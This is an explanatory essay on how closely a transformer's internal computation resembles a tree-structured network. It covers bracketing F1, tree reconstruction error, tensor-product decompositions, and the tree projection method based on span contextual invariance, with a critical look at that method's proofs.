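# Measuring how tree-structured a transformer's internal computation is

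## What it means for a transformer to compute like a tree

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, represents a sentence as a list of vectors, one for each word, and can update each vector using information from any of the others. Linguists usually describe a sentence as a tree, in which words combine into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, until they form the whole sentence. A transformer could compute this way, but its design does not require it to. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that finds the tree-structured computation closest to a trained transformer's and measures how close it is.

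### Trees over a sentence

A span is a run of neighbouring words. The sentence *red apples are delicious*, an example from Murty and colleagues, has ten spans: four single words, three pairs, two triples and the whole sentence. *Red delicious* is not a span because its words are not neighbours.

A binary tree selects some of these spans and arranges them so that each one longer than a word splits into exactly two parts. A span that forms a node of the tree is a constituent of that tree. Four words allow five binary trees. All five contain the single words and the whole sentence, so they differ only in two constituents each:

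| | Binary tree | Constituents besides the words and the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A | ((red apples) (are delicious)) | red apples; are delicious |
| B | (((red apples) are) delicious) | red apples; red apples are |
| C | ((red (apples are)) delicious) | apples are; red apples are |
| D | (red ((apples are) delicious)) | apples are; apples are delicious |
| E | (red (apples (are delicious))) | are delicious; apples are delicious |

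The number of trees grows quickly with length. Ten words allow 4,862, and twenty words about 1.8 billion.

Most linguists would pick tree A, partly because a pronoun can replace *red apples* (*they are delicious*), but no similar word can replace *apples are*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004, major revision 2025) describes several such tests and adds that their significance depends on one's theory of syntax. Some strings have two good trees. In *big dogs and cats*, *big* can modify *dogs* alone or *dogs and cats*.

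### Composing meanings, and composing vectors

Trees matter for meaning because of the principle of compositionality: the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the whole means. The logician Richard Montague gave the principle a mathematical form in 1970. Let m be the function that assigns meanings to expressions, and let F be a rule of syntax that joins two expressions into one. Then m is compositional if every such F has a matching function G on meanings, with

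m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)).

When G joins *red apples* to *are delicious*, its only inputs are the meanings of those two phrases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates a consequence of this with *the kitten ate the treat* and *the treat was eaten by the kitten*. If those two sentences have the same meaning, no later step can treat them differently, because the information about which noun was the subject is gone.

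A tree-structured network does the same thing with vectors. Each word w has an embedding e(w), a vector that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A function h, itself a small neural network, takes two vectors and returns one of the same length. The network's output g is then

g(w) = e(w) for a single word, and
g(constituent) = h(g(left part), g(right part)) for anything longer.

Under tree A, the network first computes h(e(red), e(apples)) and h(e(are), e(delicious)), then applies h to the two results. Under tree B, it computes h(h(h(e(red), e(apples)), e(are)), e(delicious)), which is generally a different vector. Richard Socher and colleagues built networks of this kind in 2013, but transformers have since largely replaced them.

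Philosophers have wondered whether compositionality rules anything out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a formal result that any semantics can be recast as compositional if the meanings are allowed to be abstract enough. This worry has less force for a transformer, because its vectors are fixed before anyone looks for a tree, and researchers can't redefine them to make the tree fit.

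### What a transformer does

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the architecture. Each word starts as an embedding, plus a second vector that encodes its position. (Real systems split text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, but "word" will do here.) The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the original encoder. Each layer has two stages. The first is attention: for each word, the layer computes a weight for every word in the sentence, itself included, and forms the weighted sum

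new vector for word i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · value(j),

where value(j) is a transformed copy of word j's current vector. The weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to one, and they come from dot products between further transformed copies of the two words' vectors. In the second stage, a small feed-forward network processes each word's vector separately. The original model ran eight such attention computations, called heads, side by side in every layer.

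The vector a transformer outputs for *apples* is a contextual vector, which means it depends on the sentence the word appears in. A transformer has no separate vector for a phrase, so Murty and colleagues add up the contextual vectors of the words in a span and treat the sum as the span's contextual vector.

In an encoder, every position can draw on every other. A left-to-right language model, the kind that generates text, masks out later positions, so *apples* can draw on *red* but not on *delicious*. Murty and colleagues studied encoders. The difference matters when applying their ideas to a left-to-right model, because the mask gives *red apples* at the start of a sentence the same vector whatever follows, whether or not the model computes like a tree.

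Nothing in this design imposes a tree. One layer is enough to carry information between any two words of an encoder's input, however far apart they stand. There is no component whose job is to merge *red* and *apples* into a phrase. The number of vectors doesn't even come out right: a transformer has four of them for a four-word sentence, from the bottom layer to the top, while a binary tree over four words has seven nodes. If a trained transformer nevertheless behaves like a tree-structured network, that is something it learned. (It may do so without attention patterns that look like a tree, which is a separate matter.)

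### Why a constituent's vector ignores the rest of the sentence

The measurement rests on a simple property of tree-structured networks. The vector of a constituent cannot depend on any word outside it.

The proof is by induction from the leaves of the tree to the root. A single word's vector is its embedding, which is the same in every sentence. If the claim holds for the two parts of a longer constituent, it also holds for the constituent, because the constituent's vector is h applied only to the vectors of those parts.

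A tree-structured network that has *red apples* as a constituent of both *red apples are delicious* and *the child threw red apples at the wall* must compute the same vector, h(e(red), e(apples)), for the phrase in both sentences. An encoder can produce two different vectors, say v₁ and v₂, and then no tree-structured network with that constituent can match both. For Euclidean distance, the triangle inequality implies that the network's errors on the two sentences add up to at least the distance between v₁ and v₂. Context-dependence of constituents therefore makes the tree fit worse, and it can be measured inside a transformer.

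The property constrains only the vectors of constituents. Under tree A the network never computes a vector for *apples are*, so the transformer's vector for that span may vary with context by any amount. Context can also affect a constituent's vector indirectly, because the surrounding words might determine which subtree a span such as *big dogs and cats* receives, and a different subtree means a different vector. A constituent that appears in only one sentence of the data doesn't test the property, because a large enough network can match whatever single vector the transformer produces for it.

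Ordinary language often violates the property. In *I saw a crane pick up a steel beam*, people take the crane to be a machine because of the beam, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out. In *She had a long day*, the referent of *she* may appear only in an earlier sentence. *Pull strings* has an idiomatic meaning that can't be derived from the meanings of *pull* and *strings*, although *pull legal strings* suggests that the individual words still contribute to it. Semanticists usually reply that the crane sentence has two representations, one with a bird and one with a machine, that both are fully compositional, and that world knowledge selects between them. But a transformer receives only the string of words, so it has to do the selecting itself, and the natural place to record the result is the vector for *crane*. A tree-structured network could take the beam into account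 only at the node where the two phrases meet, and could not then revise the vector for *crane* lower in the tree.

We should therefore expect a competent model's computation to differ somewhat from any tree, so the question is how much it differs, and for which spans. Linguists disagree about how much of language resists composition. Some construction grammarians, who treat patterns such as *X takes Y for granted* as basic units, think such semi-flexible expressions might be the core of language rather than its fringe.

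### Why right answers don't settle it

Testing what the model does is much easier than examining its vectors. The usual test is for compositional generalization, which means correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that were present in training. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a well-known example, in which a model must translate English sentences into logical formulas. The word *hedgehog* appears in the training sentences only as a subject (*A hedgehog ate the cake*), but in the test it appears as an object (*The baby liked the hedgehog*). Other test items put a modified phrase such as *the cake on the table* in a new position, or nest clauses more deeply than any training sentence does.

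In-domain accuracy, measured on held-out examples from the same distribution as the training data, was 96–99%. Accuracy on the new combinations was 16–35%, with a standard deviation of 6–8 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. These were small models from 2020, trained on this task alone, and the figures don't indicate what current language models can do. They do show that models with nearly the same in-domain accuracy can differ widely in accuracy on new combinations.

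A model that passes the harder test may still not have computed anything tree-shaped. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) observes that the items with a familiar word in a new role, like the hedgehog ones, amount to filling fixed templates. A model with templates and a dictionary could get them right without representing phrases.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or returning the most frequent letter, and then tested them on sequences left out of training. Models trained only on final outputs seemed to generalize, but mainly to new sequences that had the same overall effect as one seen in training. For example, if the most frequent letter in a string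 is a vowel, discarding the consonants before or after picking that letter gives the same result. When the researchers removed such overlaps between training and test, performance dropped to near zero.

A model might also fail Kim and Linzen's test for reasons that have little to do with how it interprets sentences. *ReCOGS* (2023) traces much of the test's difficulty to incidental details in the format of the logical formulas.

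Fixing the flaws in these particular tests would not generally solve the problem, because two systems can behave identically but work differently inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a feed-forward chain, in which signals only move forward, that have exactly the same input–output law at a given delay. No number of input–output trials at that delay can tell them apart, but recording from a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. This example concerns feedback rather than tree structure, but the same reasoning applies.

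The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes three kinds of compositionality. Outcome compositionality is behaviour that looks compositional from outside, though someone who says *better late than never* may have memorized the phrase. State compositionality means that a compositional analysis fits the system's structure, whether or not the system carries out the steps of that analysis. Process compositionality means that the system carries out those steps. Behavioural tests can only show outcome compositionality. Fitting a tree-structured network to a transformer's vectors can also give evidence of state compositionality, but arguably not of process compositionality, since the two networks may produce similar vectors by different steps.

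### Comparing two trees

The standard measure of how closely a tree recovered from a transformer matches the tree a linguist would draw, called the reference tree, is bracketing F1, also known as PARSEVAL. Precision is the share of the recovered tree's constituents that also occur in the reference tree, recall is the share of the reference tree's constituents that also occur in the recovered tree, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

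Let tree A be the reference and tree B the recovered tree, and leave out single words, which always match. Tree A has *red apples*, *are delicious* and the whole sentence. Tree B has *red apples*, *red apples are* and the whole sentence. The trees share two of their three constituents, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. The three scores are always equal when both trees are binary, because binary trees over the same sentence have the same number of constituents. They can differ when the reference is flatter. If the linguist joined *red apples*, *are* and *delicious* in one step, the reference would have two constituents, and tree A as the recovered tree would score 2/3 on precision, 1 on recall and 0.8 on F1.

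A model with a low F1 may still be tree-like, because it may closely follow a tree that differs from the one given by the linguist's theory of syntax. A middling F1 is also not much of an achievement by itself. The five trees in the table have an average F1 of 0.6 against tree A, so random guessing on a four-word sentence scores 0.6 on average. (Some scorers also leave out the whole sentence, since it always matches, which lowers the average to 0.4.) Random guessing scores lower on longer sentences, but Murty and colleagues still measured an F1 of 44.9 out of 100 for random trees on Kim and Linzen's data.

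## Fitting a tree-structured model when the trees are supplied

If linguists have already drawn a tree for every sentence, we can test directly whether a transformer follows those trees. We train a network structured according to the trees to reproduce the transformer's vectors, then measure the remaining error. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, gave this procedure a general form and named the remaining error tree reconstruction error (TRE).

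### Tree reconstruction error

Let f(x) be the vector that the model under study produces for an input x, which may be a word, a phrase or a sentence. Let g be a tree-structured network with word vectors e(w) and composition function h, as defined earlier, running on the tree supplied for x. The researcher picks a distance δ between vectors and then finds the network that minimizes

Σₓ δ(f(x), g(x)).

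TRE for one input is the distance δ(f(x), g(x)) that remains after this fit, and TRE for a dataset is the average over its inputs. Training always adjusts the word vectors, and it also adjusts h if the researcher gives h free parameters. The trees and the distance function δ stay fixed. Andreas proves that, for a fixed h, TRE is zero on every input exactly when f(x) = h(f(left part), f(right part)) always holds, which is Montague's condition with vectors in place of meanings.

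A toy case with three words shows how this works. Suppose a model produces single numbers instead of vectors: 1 for *red*, 2 for *apples*, 3 for *fall*, and 12 for *red apples fall*. Let h(a, b) = a + 2b, and let δ be the absolute difference. Under the tree ((red apples) fall), the network's value for the sentence is

e(red) + 2e(apples) + 2e(fall).

Copying the word values from the model gives the sentence a value of 11, which is 1 too low. The best fit raises e(apples) to 2.5, which makes the sentence exact but leaves an error of 0.5 on the word *apples*, for a TRE of 0.125 over the four inputs. Under (red (apples fall)), the sentence's value becomes e(red) + 2e(apples) + 4e(fall), and copying gives 17, which is 5 too high. The best fit lowers e(fall) to 1.75, for a TRE of about 0.31, so the model is closer to the first tree.

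If the data contained only the sentence and not the single words, the word values could be chosen to eliminate any discrepancy, and TRE would be zero under both trees.

### How flexible the composition function should be

The example works because h treats its two inputs differently. If h were plain addition, both trees would give e(red) + e(apples) + e(fall), so the error couldn't show which tree the model follows. The error is just as uninformative when h is unrestricted. Andreas points out that if every input has its own tree, some h always achieves zero error, because it can list the right output for each pair of inputs. This requires different parts to have different vectors, which is rarely a problem with continuous vectors. The supplied tree therefore affects the result only when h lies between these extremes, and there is no general rule for how restricted h should be.

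Andreas used addition to compose two-word compounds, which have only one possible tree. The vectors came from an older kind of model that gives each word or word pair one fixed vector. People tended to rate compounds with a higher TRE as less compositional (the correlation between TRE and the ratings was −0.34). *Application form* and *polo shirt* had some of the lowest errors, and *lip service* and *nest egg* had some of the highest. For inputs where order matters, Andreas used h(a, b) = Aa + Bb, with learned matrices A and B.

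Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, compared several composition functions on transformers. They trained probes to predict a phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts, using 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English text with hand-annotated syntax trees. The part vectors come from the transformer itself, and each prediction covers a single merge, so errors don't build up along the tree as they can with TRE. The table gives the probe's error divided by the distance from its prediction to a random phrase's vector, so 1 is chance level and lower is better. For these results, each phrase's vector is the average of its word vectors in the last layer.

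| Model | Copy left part | Copy right part | Add parts | Weighted sum plus constant | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| DeBERTa | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Liu and Neubig conclude that a weighted sum plus a constant approximates composition well, and the neural network is no more accurate. But copying the right part's representation is almost as accurate. In binary trees for English, the right part usually contains most of the words, as in ((in) (the marketplace)), so the representations of the phrase and its right part are largely averages over the same words. Much of the low error may reflect this overlap rather than composition.

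The scores also match human judgment poorly. On 1,001 idioms and matched ordinary phrases, the highest correlation between a model's score and people's ratings of compositionality was 0.19, and several were near zero. Liu and Neubig favour the interpretation that the models fail to separate idioms from ordinary phrases. The score may also measure something other than compositionality. For most of the models it rose with phrase length, while the human ratings didn't.

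A more basic limitation is that the experiment doesn't test whether a constituent keeps the same vector when the words around it change, because the probes use vectors for phrases processed on their own.

### What to compare the error with

A low error alone is weak evidence of tree structure, because some sets of vectors are easy to fit for unrelated reasons. The extreme case is a model that produces the same vector for every input. Andreas saw this problem when training 100 pairs of networks to play a communication game in which one network describes objects to the other. Pairs with lower TRE tended to do worse at the game (r = 0.57 between TRE and reward), largely because many of the low-error languages were trivial, such as those that used the same message every time.

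Transformers have a milder version of the problem, since their vectors tend to cluster in a narrow cone. In RoBERTa, if the vector of the special token at the start represents the phrase, copying the left part's vector gives a cosine similarity of 0.9985 to the true vector. Liu and Neubig therefore divided by the distance to a random phrase.

The choice of divisor can change the conclusion. Pandey (2023), in *Syntax-guided Neural Module Distillation to Probe Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, fitted syntax-shaped networks to the sentence vectors of five transformers. Each grammar rule, such as the one that joins a noun phrase and a verb phrase into a sentence, had its own composition function, giving 273 functions for 1,494 short sentences. Pandey divided the squared error on held-out sentences by the average squared distance between two sentence vectors. With a linear function for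 each rule, the ratio was 0.77 for BERT and 0.54 to 0.61 for the other four models. With two-layer functions, it fell to 0.63 for BERT and 0.50 to 0.54 for the others. Pandey interprets these ratios as the share of variance the syntactic network fails to explain, and suggests that much of composition is linear.

However, the average squared distance between two random vectors is twice their variance. Always guessing the average vector, whatever the sentence, would therefore score about 0.5, and none of the fits clearly beats that. The networks may have had too little data, with around a million parameters per function and only 1,250 training sentences, so these results don't show that the transformers ignore syntax. The form of the function also matters. A linear layer followed by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, scored 4.17 on BERT, probably because its output can't match the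 negative numbers in BERT's vectors.

A better control changes the structure and keeps everything else the same. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019), a study of image recognition, does this by dividing the TRE for an image's real attributes by the TRE for randomly assigned ones, because some representations are easier to decompose whatever the attributes. The equivalent for sentences would be to refit the network on random trees. If random trees fit as well as the linguist's, a low error isn't evidence for the linguist's trees.

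Researchers must also check that the model itself produces the vector they predict. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, trained small transformers on commands such as *jump twice* and fitted composition functions to their vectors. They report that the fitting error predicts accuracy on new combinations as they add noise words to the training data (R² = 0.73). But they define the target vector for *jump twice* as the average of the vectors for *jump* and *twice*, which a linear function of the two parts can compute exactly for any transformer, trained or not. Any remaining error must come from the fitted functions' training or limited form, so it is hard to interpret as evidence about composition in the transformer.

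### Binding words to positions

Tensor-product decompositions take a different approach. They don't compute a vector for each phrase. They describe a sentence as a set of words (fillers), each paired with a position (its role), and add up the pairs:

vector ≈ M · flatten(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ).

Here fᵢ is a vector for the i-th word and rᵢ is a vector for its position, or role. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other to give a matrix. Flattening turns the summed matrix into one long vector, and M is a linear map. The researcher supplies the role scheme, and training finds the vectors and M. The role of *red* in ((red apples) fall) would be "left part of the left part" under a tree scheme and "first word" under a linear scheme.

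In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) applied this to recurrent networks that encode a string of up to six digits as one vector and reproduce the string from that vector. They avoided the problem of scale by substituting the fitted vector for the real one and counting how often the network still produced the right string. A network that reads left to right did so over 99% of the time with roles that count from both ends, 87% with roles that count from the left, and 11% with roles that count from the right. The results for sentence encoders of that period were much less clear. On most tests, a scheme that gave every word the same role, and so discarded word order, fitted nearly as well as any other.

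McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to large language models. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* covers seven open-weight models, from GPT-2-XL to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the vector each model produces for its final period, then gave the decoder fitted vectors in place of the model's own. On sentences with varied syntax, roles that count a word's position from both ends of the sentence consistently beat roles taken from a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. McCoy and colleagues infer that the period's vector mainly records word order. The experiment covers only that position, so a model could still build phrases elsewhere.

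In a larger experiment on one model, GPT-OSS-20b, the researchers replaced the vectors for nearly all of the input, at every layer, on six tasks that included arithmetic, logic and turning active sentences into passive ones. The model's behaviour stayed largely the same. They could also edit the vectors for *the clever doctor helped the lawyer* so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is good evidence that the model uses something like word–position pairs, but weaker evidence for any particular set of positions, because a scheme with finer distinctions can always reproduce a coarser one. McCoy and colleagues describe the structure of the model's vectors but leave open how the model produces them, and they don't claim that it computes tensor products.

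Compute is a constraint at this scale, and each new hypothesis about structure needs its own fit. The GPT-OSS experiments took a little over 3,000 hours on high-end GPUs, while all of Liu and Neubig's probes on much smaller models took about 100 GPU hours.

### When the model follows a different tree

All these methods need someone to decide what the right structure is, which is easy in arithmetic because the order of operations determines the tree. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (Russin, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) examined transformers trained on mathematics problems. In (4 + 2)/3, for example, the vector for the plus sign should reflect the intermediate result, 6. Across several kinds of expression, distances between a standard transformer's operator vectors correlated at 0.31 with differences between those operators' intermediate results,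 and at 0.17 with differences between the results of other operators in the same problem. This analysis required the tree but no composition function.

English has no such tree, and even a single theory of syntax may not produce binary trees. Liu and Neubig had to split the Treebank's flatter phrases automatically, and they acknowledge that some of the resulting parts aren't syntactically meaningful. Pandey notes that a poor fit may be due to the grammar rather than the transformer.

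Supplying the trees has the same main weakness as bracketing F1, which is that a tree-structured model gets a bad score if its tree isn't the one the researcher had in mind. In the 2018 digit experiments, one of the networks was tree-structured by construction, with trees that grouped digits according to their values. Roles taken from those trees fitted it well, and the other five schemes all failed. A researcher who didn't know about the trees and tried only the other five schemes would have found no recognizable structure in the network.

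Nobody knows in advance which trees, if any, a trained transformer follows. A high error could therefore mean that the model follows no tree, that it follows a different tree from the one supplied, or that h has the wrong form. Trying every alternative isn't feasible, because long sentences have far too many binary trees and all the sentences in a dataset share the same h. Andreas left this case open, noting that one would have to infer the trees and fit the network at the same time. Murty and colleagues avoid this problem with tree projections, which search over all trees without training a network for each.

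## Finding the closest tree without being given one

Murty and colleagues start from the problem they would ideally solve, which is to choose a binary tree for every sentence in a dataset and, at the same time, the tree-structured network that best reproduces the transformer's vectors along those trees. Write v(p, S) for the transformer's contextual vector for span p in sentence S, g(p) for the network's output for p, T(S) for the tree over S, and d for a distance between vectors. The total error is

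L(g, T) = Σ_S Σ_{p in T(S)} d(g(p), v(p, S)).

The inner sum covers every constituent of the tree, from single words up to the whole sentence. Murty and colleagues define the transformer's exact tree projection as the network and trees with the lowest total error.

Finding the closest tree for each sentence directly is infeasible because all the sentences share one network. A new tree for one sentence can change which network is best, which can in turn change the best tree for another sentence. A hundred ten-word sentences allow 4,862¹⁰⁰ combinations of trees (more than 10³⁶⁸), and each would need its own training run.

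### Span contextual invariance

The way around this is to use the property from earlier, that a tree-structured network's vector for a constituent cannot depend on words outside it. If a transformer computes along a tree, hiding the rest of the sentence should make little difference to the vectors of that tree's constituents. So Murty and colleagues run the transformer again for each span, this time blocking attention from the span to the words outside it. The result is the span's context-free vector, u(p). The span contextual invariance (SCI) of p in S is the distance between the two vectors:

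SCI(S, p) = d(v(p, S), u(p)).

Despite the name, a low value means high invariance. The SCI of a whole tree is the sum over its constituents:

SCI(S, T) = Σ_{p in T} SCI(S, p).

In the experiments, d is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. It ignores length, so the distance is the same whether a span's vector is the sum or the average of its word vectors.

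Take *red apples are delicious* again, with invented SCI values of 0.05 for *red apples*, 0.40 for *apples are*, 0.10 for *are delicious*, 0.30 for *red apples are* and 0.25 for *apples are delicious*. The five trees then have these totals:

| | Binary tree | SCI of its two middle constituents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ((red apples) (are delicious)) | 0.05 + 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B | (((red apples) are) delicious) | 0.05 + 0.30 | 0.35 |
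| C | ((red (apples are)) delicious) | 0.40 + 0.30 | 0.70 |
| D | (red ((apples are) delicious)) | 0.40 + 0.25 | 0.65 |
| E | (red (apples (are delicious))) | 0.10 + 0.25 | 0.35 |

The table leaves out single words, which add the same amount to every tree, and the whole sentence, which adds nothing because it has no words outside it to block. Tree A has the lowest total, so it is the approximate tree projection for this sentence.

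Finding the closest tree doesn't require training a network or consulting a linguist. A twenty-word sentence has only 210 possible spans, and a tree's SCI is a sum over its spans, so standard parsing algorithms can find the tree with the lowest SCI in polynomial time without listing every tree.

### Why low SCI guarantees a good fit

SCI never mentions the network g, so it isn't obvious that minimizing it has anything to do with the ideal problem. Theorem 1 supplies the connection. It bounds the error of the best fit by the summed SCI of the lowest-SCI trees:

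min over g and T of L(g, T) ≤ Σ_S min over T(S) of SCI(S, T(S)).

To prove it, fix any choice of trees and build a network that outputs exactly the context-free vectors. For single words this is easy: set the embedding e(w) to u(w). For longer constituents, the composition function h has to satisfy

h(u(left part), u(right part)) = u(constituent).

For example, h must map the pair u(red), u(apples) to u(red apples). The dataset contains finitely many constituents, so this is a finite list of inputs and required outputs, and a large enough neural network can reproduce it. (The list must not demand two different outputs for the same pair of input vectors, but with continuous vectors such a clash is unlikely.)

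This network's error on each constituent is the distance from u(p) to v(p, S), which is the SCI, so its total error is the summed SCI of the trees. The best network for those trees has a total error no larger than this.

That holds for any choice of trees, so it holds for the choice that minimizes the summed SCI. One sentence's SCI doesn't depend on the tree of any other sentence, so we can minimize each sentence's SCI separately and add up the results.

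A low summed SCI guarantees that some tree-structured network fits the transformer closely, but a high one doesn't rule out a close fit that uses vectors other than the context-free ones. For example, a transformer might give *red apples* the same vector in every sentence, but only because the final period is always visible. Blocking the period creates a situation that never occurred in training, and the vector changes. The phrase then has a high SCI even though a tree-structured network could match its contextual vectors perfectly.

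### When the bound becomes an equality

To rule out cases like this, Murty and colleagues introduce Assumption 1. For every span p, they assume that no single vector has a lower total distance to the span's contextual vectors than u(p) does:

min over x of Σ_S d(v(p, S), x) = Σ_S d(v(p, S), u(p)),

where both sums run over all sentences that contain p. Corollary 1.1 is that, under this assumption, the two sides of Theorem 1 are equal and the lowest-SCI trees are the exact tree projection.

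The proof regroups the total error by span. The network must use the same vector g(p) for a span wherever it occurs, and its error on that span is the total distance from g(p) to the contextual vectors. By Assumption 1, the context-free vector u(p) is the best available choice of g(p) for every span, so the network that outputs these vectors is optimal for any given trees. The trees with the lowest SCI therefore also have the lowest error.

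Murty and colleagues tested the assumption by measuring the cosine distance between u(p) and the vector that minimizes the total, using randomly sampled spans at several points in training. The distance eventually fell below 0.05 on Kim and Linzen's data and on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography paired with logical forms. It did not fall below 0.05 on M-PCFGSET, whose inputs are nested list operations such as *copy* and *reverse*. They conclude that the assumption approximately holds on two of the three datasets.

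A cosine distance of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Suppose a span has n contextual vectors, and let U be their sum after scaling each to length one. The direction of U minimizes the total cosine distance to these vectors, and that minimum is n − |U|. A vector at cosine distance δ from U has a total of n − |U|(1 − δ), which is larger by δ|U|. Since |U| is at most n, the excess is at most δ per occurrence. A binary tree over ten words has 18 constituents besides the whole sentence, so if every one of them were off by 0.05, the tree's SCI could exceed the best achievable error by 0.9. That is a worst case, and most spans may do much better. But when two trees have nearly the same SCI, we can't tell from the check which one the exact projection would return.

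The paper's appendix makes a small error about what the assumption requires for Euclidean distance. The geometric median of the contextual vectors minimizes the total distance to them, but the appendix gives their average, which minimizes the total *squared* distance. For the numbers 0, 0 and 3, the average is 1, with a total distance of 4, while the median is 0, with a total distance of 3. The error doesn't affect the experiments, which use cosine distance. For cosine distance, the appendix correctly gives the direction of U.

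### What the equality proof leaves out

The regrouping step has a more serious problem, which Murty and colleagues don't discuss. Assumption 1 covers every sentence that contains a span, but the total error counts the span only in sentences where it is a constituent. The vector that fits all of a span's occurrences best may not be the best fit for the occurrences that count.

Suppose a transformer produces single numbers, with absolute difference as the distance, and gives *red apples* the value 1 in one sentence and 3 in another. Let the context-free value be 2. Its total distance to the two contextual values is 2, the smallest possible, so Assumption 1 holds. Now suppose the tree chosen for the second sentence does not have *red apples* as a constituent. The network can then output 1 for the phrase with no error, but the SCI of the phrase in the first sentence is still 1. The summed SCI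 for these trees is therefore higher than the error of the best network, so the equality can fail.

Different subtrees cause a similar difficulty. If one sentence groups *big dogs and cats* as ((big dogs) (and cats)) and another as (big (dogs (and cats))), a tree-structured network can have two vectors for the phrase and match a different contextual vector in each sentence, but the regrouped proof allows only one vector per phrase. We could require a phrase to always have the same subtree, but then we could no longer pick the best tree for each sentence separately, which is the step that made Theorem 1 useful.

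When a span occurs in only one sentence, Assumption 1 requires its SCI to be exactly zero, because the vector closest to a single contextual vector is that vector itself. Most long spans of ordinary text occur only once, so the assumption is much stronger on a finite dataset than it looks. In the check on sampled spans, the distance from the optimal vector to the context-free vector is the SCI for any span that occurs once. A low value there shows that the span is insensitive to its context, so the assumption has to be tested on repeated spans.

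A large enough network can match any constituent that occurs only once. If no phrase of two or more words recurred in the data, the best network would therefore have no error on any phrase, and every choice of trees would solve the ideal problem equally well. SCI would still distinguish the trees, because it compares a phrase with and without its surroundings, even when the phrase appears in just one sentence. This makes SCI a stricter criterion than the ideal problem, and arguably a more relevant one. The trees it selects are worth studying because their constituents are insensitive to context, even if they don't solve the original optimization exactly.

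*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, describes the method more cautiously and presents the recovered trees as an approximate solution to the ideal problem. None of these difficulties affects Theorem 1, provided that each span has a single context-free vector.

### When a span has more than one context-free vector

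That condition often fails in practice. Murty and colleagues let the transformer use the whole sentence up to a threshold layer and block outside attention only after that layer. They note that the resulting vectors are entirely context-free only if the threshold is zero, but that tuning the threshold often gives significantly better parses.

With a threshold of two, for example, the word vectors in *red apples* already contain information from the rest of the sentence when the blocking starts. The phrase then has a different "context-free" vector in each sentence, and no tree-structured network can output all of them for the same constituent. So the network the proof relies on doesn't exist, and the summed SCI is no longer guaranteed to bound the error.

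The problem is clearest when the threshold is the top layer. Nothing is then blocked, so the two vectors of every span are identical and every tree has an SCI of zero. If Theorem 1 still applied, every transformer would be a perfect tree-structured network for any choice of trees.

Between these extremes, SCI measures how much a span depends on outside words through the later layers only. This may be reasonable, because the early layers might, for example, resolve which sense of *crane* a sentence uses before the later layers compose the meanings. But the theorem is about the whole computation, including the early layers.

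For Euclidean distance, an extra term repairs the bound. Let the network output some fixed vector c(p) for each span, such as the average of its partly masked vectors u(p, S). By the triangle inequality,

d(c(p), v(p, S)) ≤ d(c(p), u(p, S)) + d(u(p, S), v(p, S)).

The last term is the SCI with the threshold. The term before it measures how much context had already entered the span's vector below the threshold. Researchers could estimate that term from spans that appear in many sentences, and a small value would mean the original guarantee nearly holds. Cosine distance doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so this repair wouldn't apply directly to the published scores.

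Word position, which the original transformer encodes in each word's starting vector, can cause the same problem even when the threshold is zero. *The hedgehog* occupies positions 1 and 2 as a subject, but 4 and 5 in *The baby liked the hedgehog*. If the masked run keeps those positions, the phrase generally gets two different context-free vectors, and the proof fails for the same reason as before. Murty and colleagues don't discuss position encodings, so whether the guarantee covers their experiments depends on how their implementation numbers the words in a masked span.

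One way to avoid the problem is to renumber the words of every span from 1 in the masked run, which gives the span a single context-free vector. A change of position would then count as context, and could raise the SCI of phrases late in the sentence. Position encodings that represent only the distance between two words would also work, since those distances are the same wherever the span appears. We could also let the tree-structured network have a separate embedding for each word at each position. The bound would hold again, but for a less constrained kind of network, which may treat *the hedgehog* at two different positions as two unrelated phrases.

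### The network may be a lookup table

Even when Theorem 1 fully applies, it guarantees less than the phrase "tree-structured computation" suggests. The network in the proof exists because a large enough h can reproduce any finite list of inputs and outputs, so the network may be no more than a lookup table for that list.

A transformer could give *red apples*, *green apples* and *red pears* three unrelated vectors, each unaffected by the rest of the sentence. The SCI of all three phrases would then be zero. A network can match these vectors by memorizing one entry per phrase, but those entries don't determine a vector for *green pears*. The transformer would fully meet the context requirement without having learned a reusable way to combine adjectives with nouns. The theorem doesn't imply that low SCI goes together with correct behaviour on new combinations, so researchers have to test that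 by experiment.

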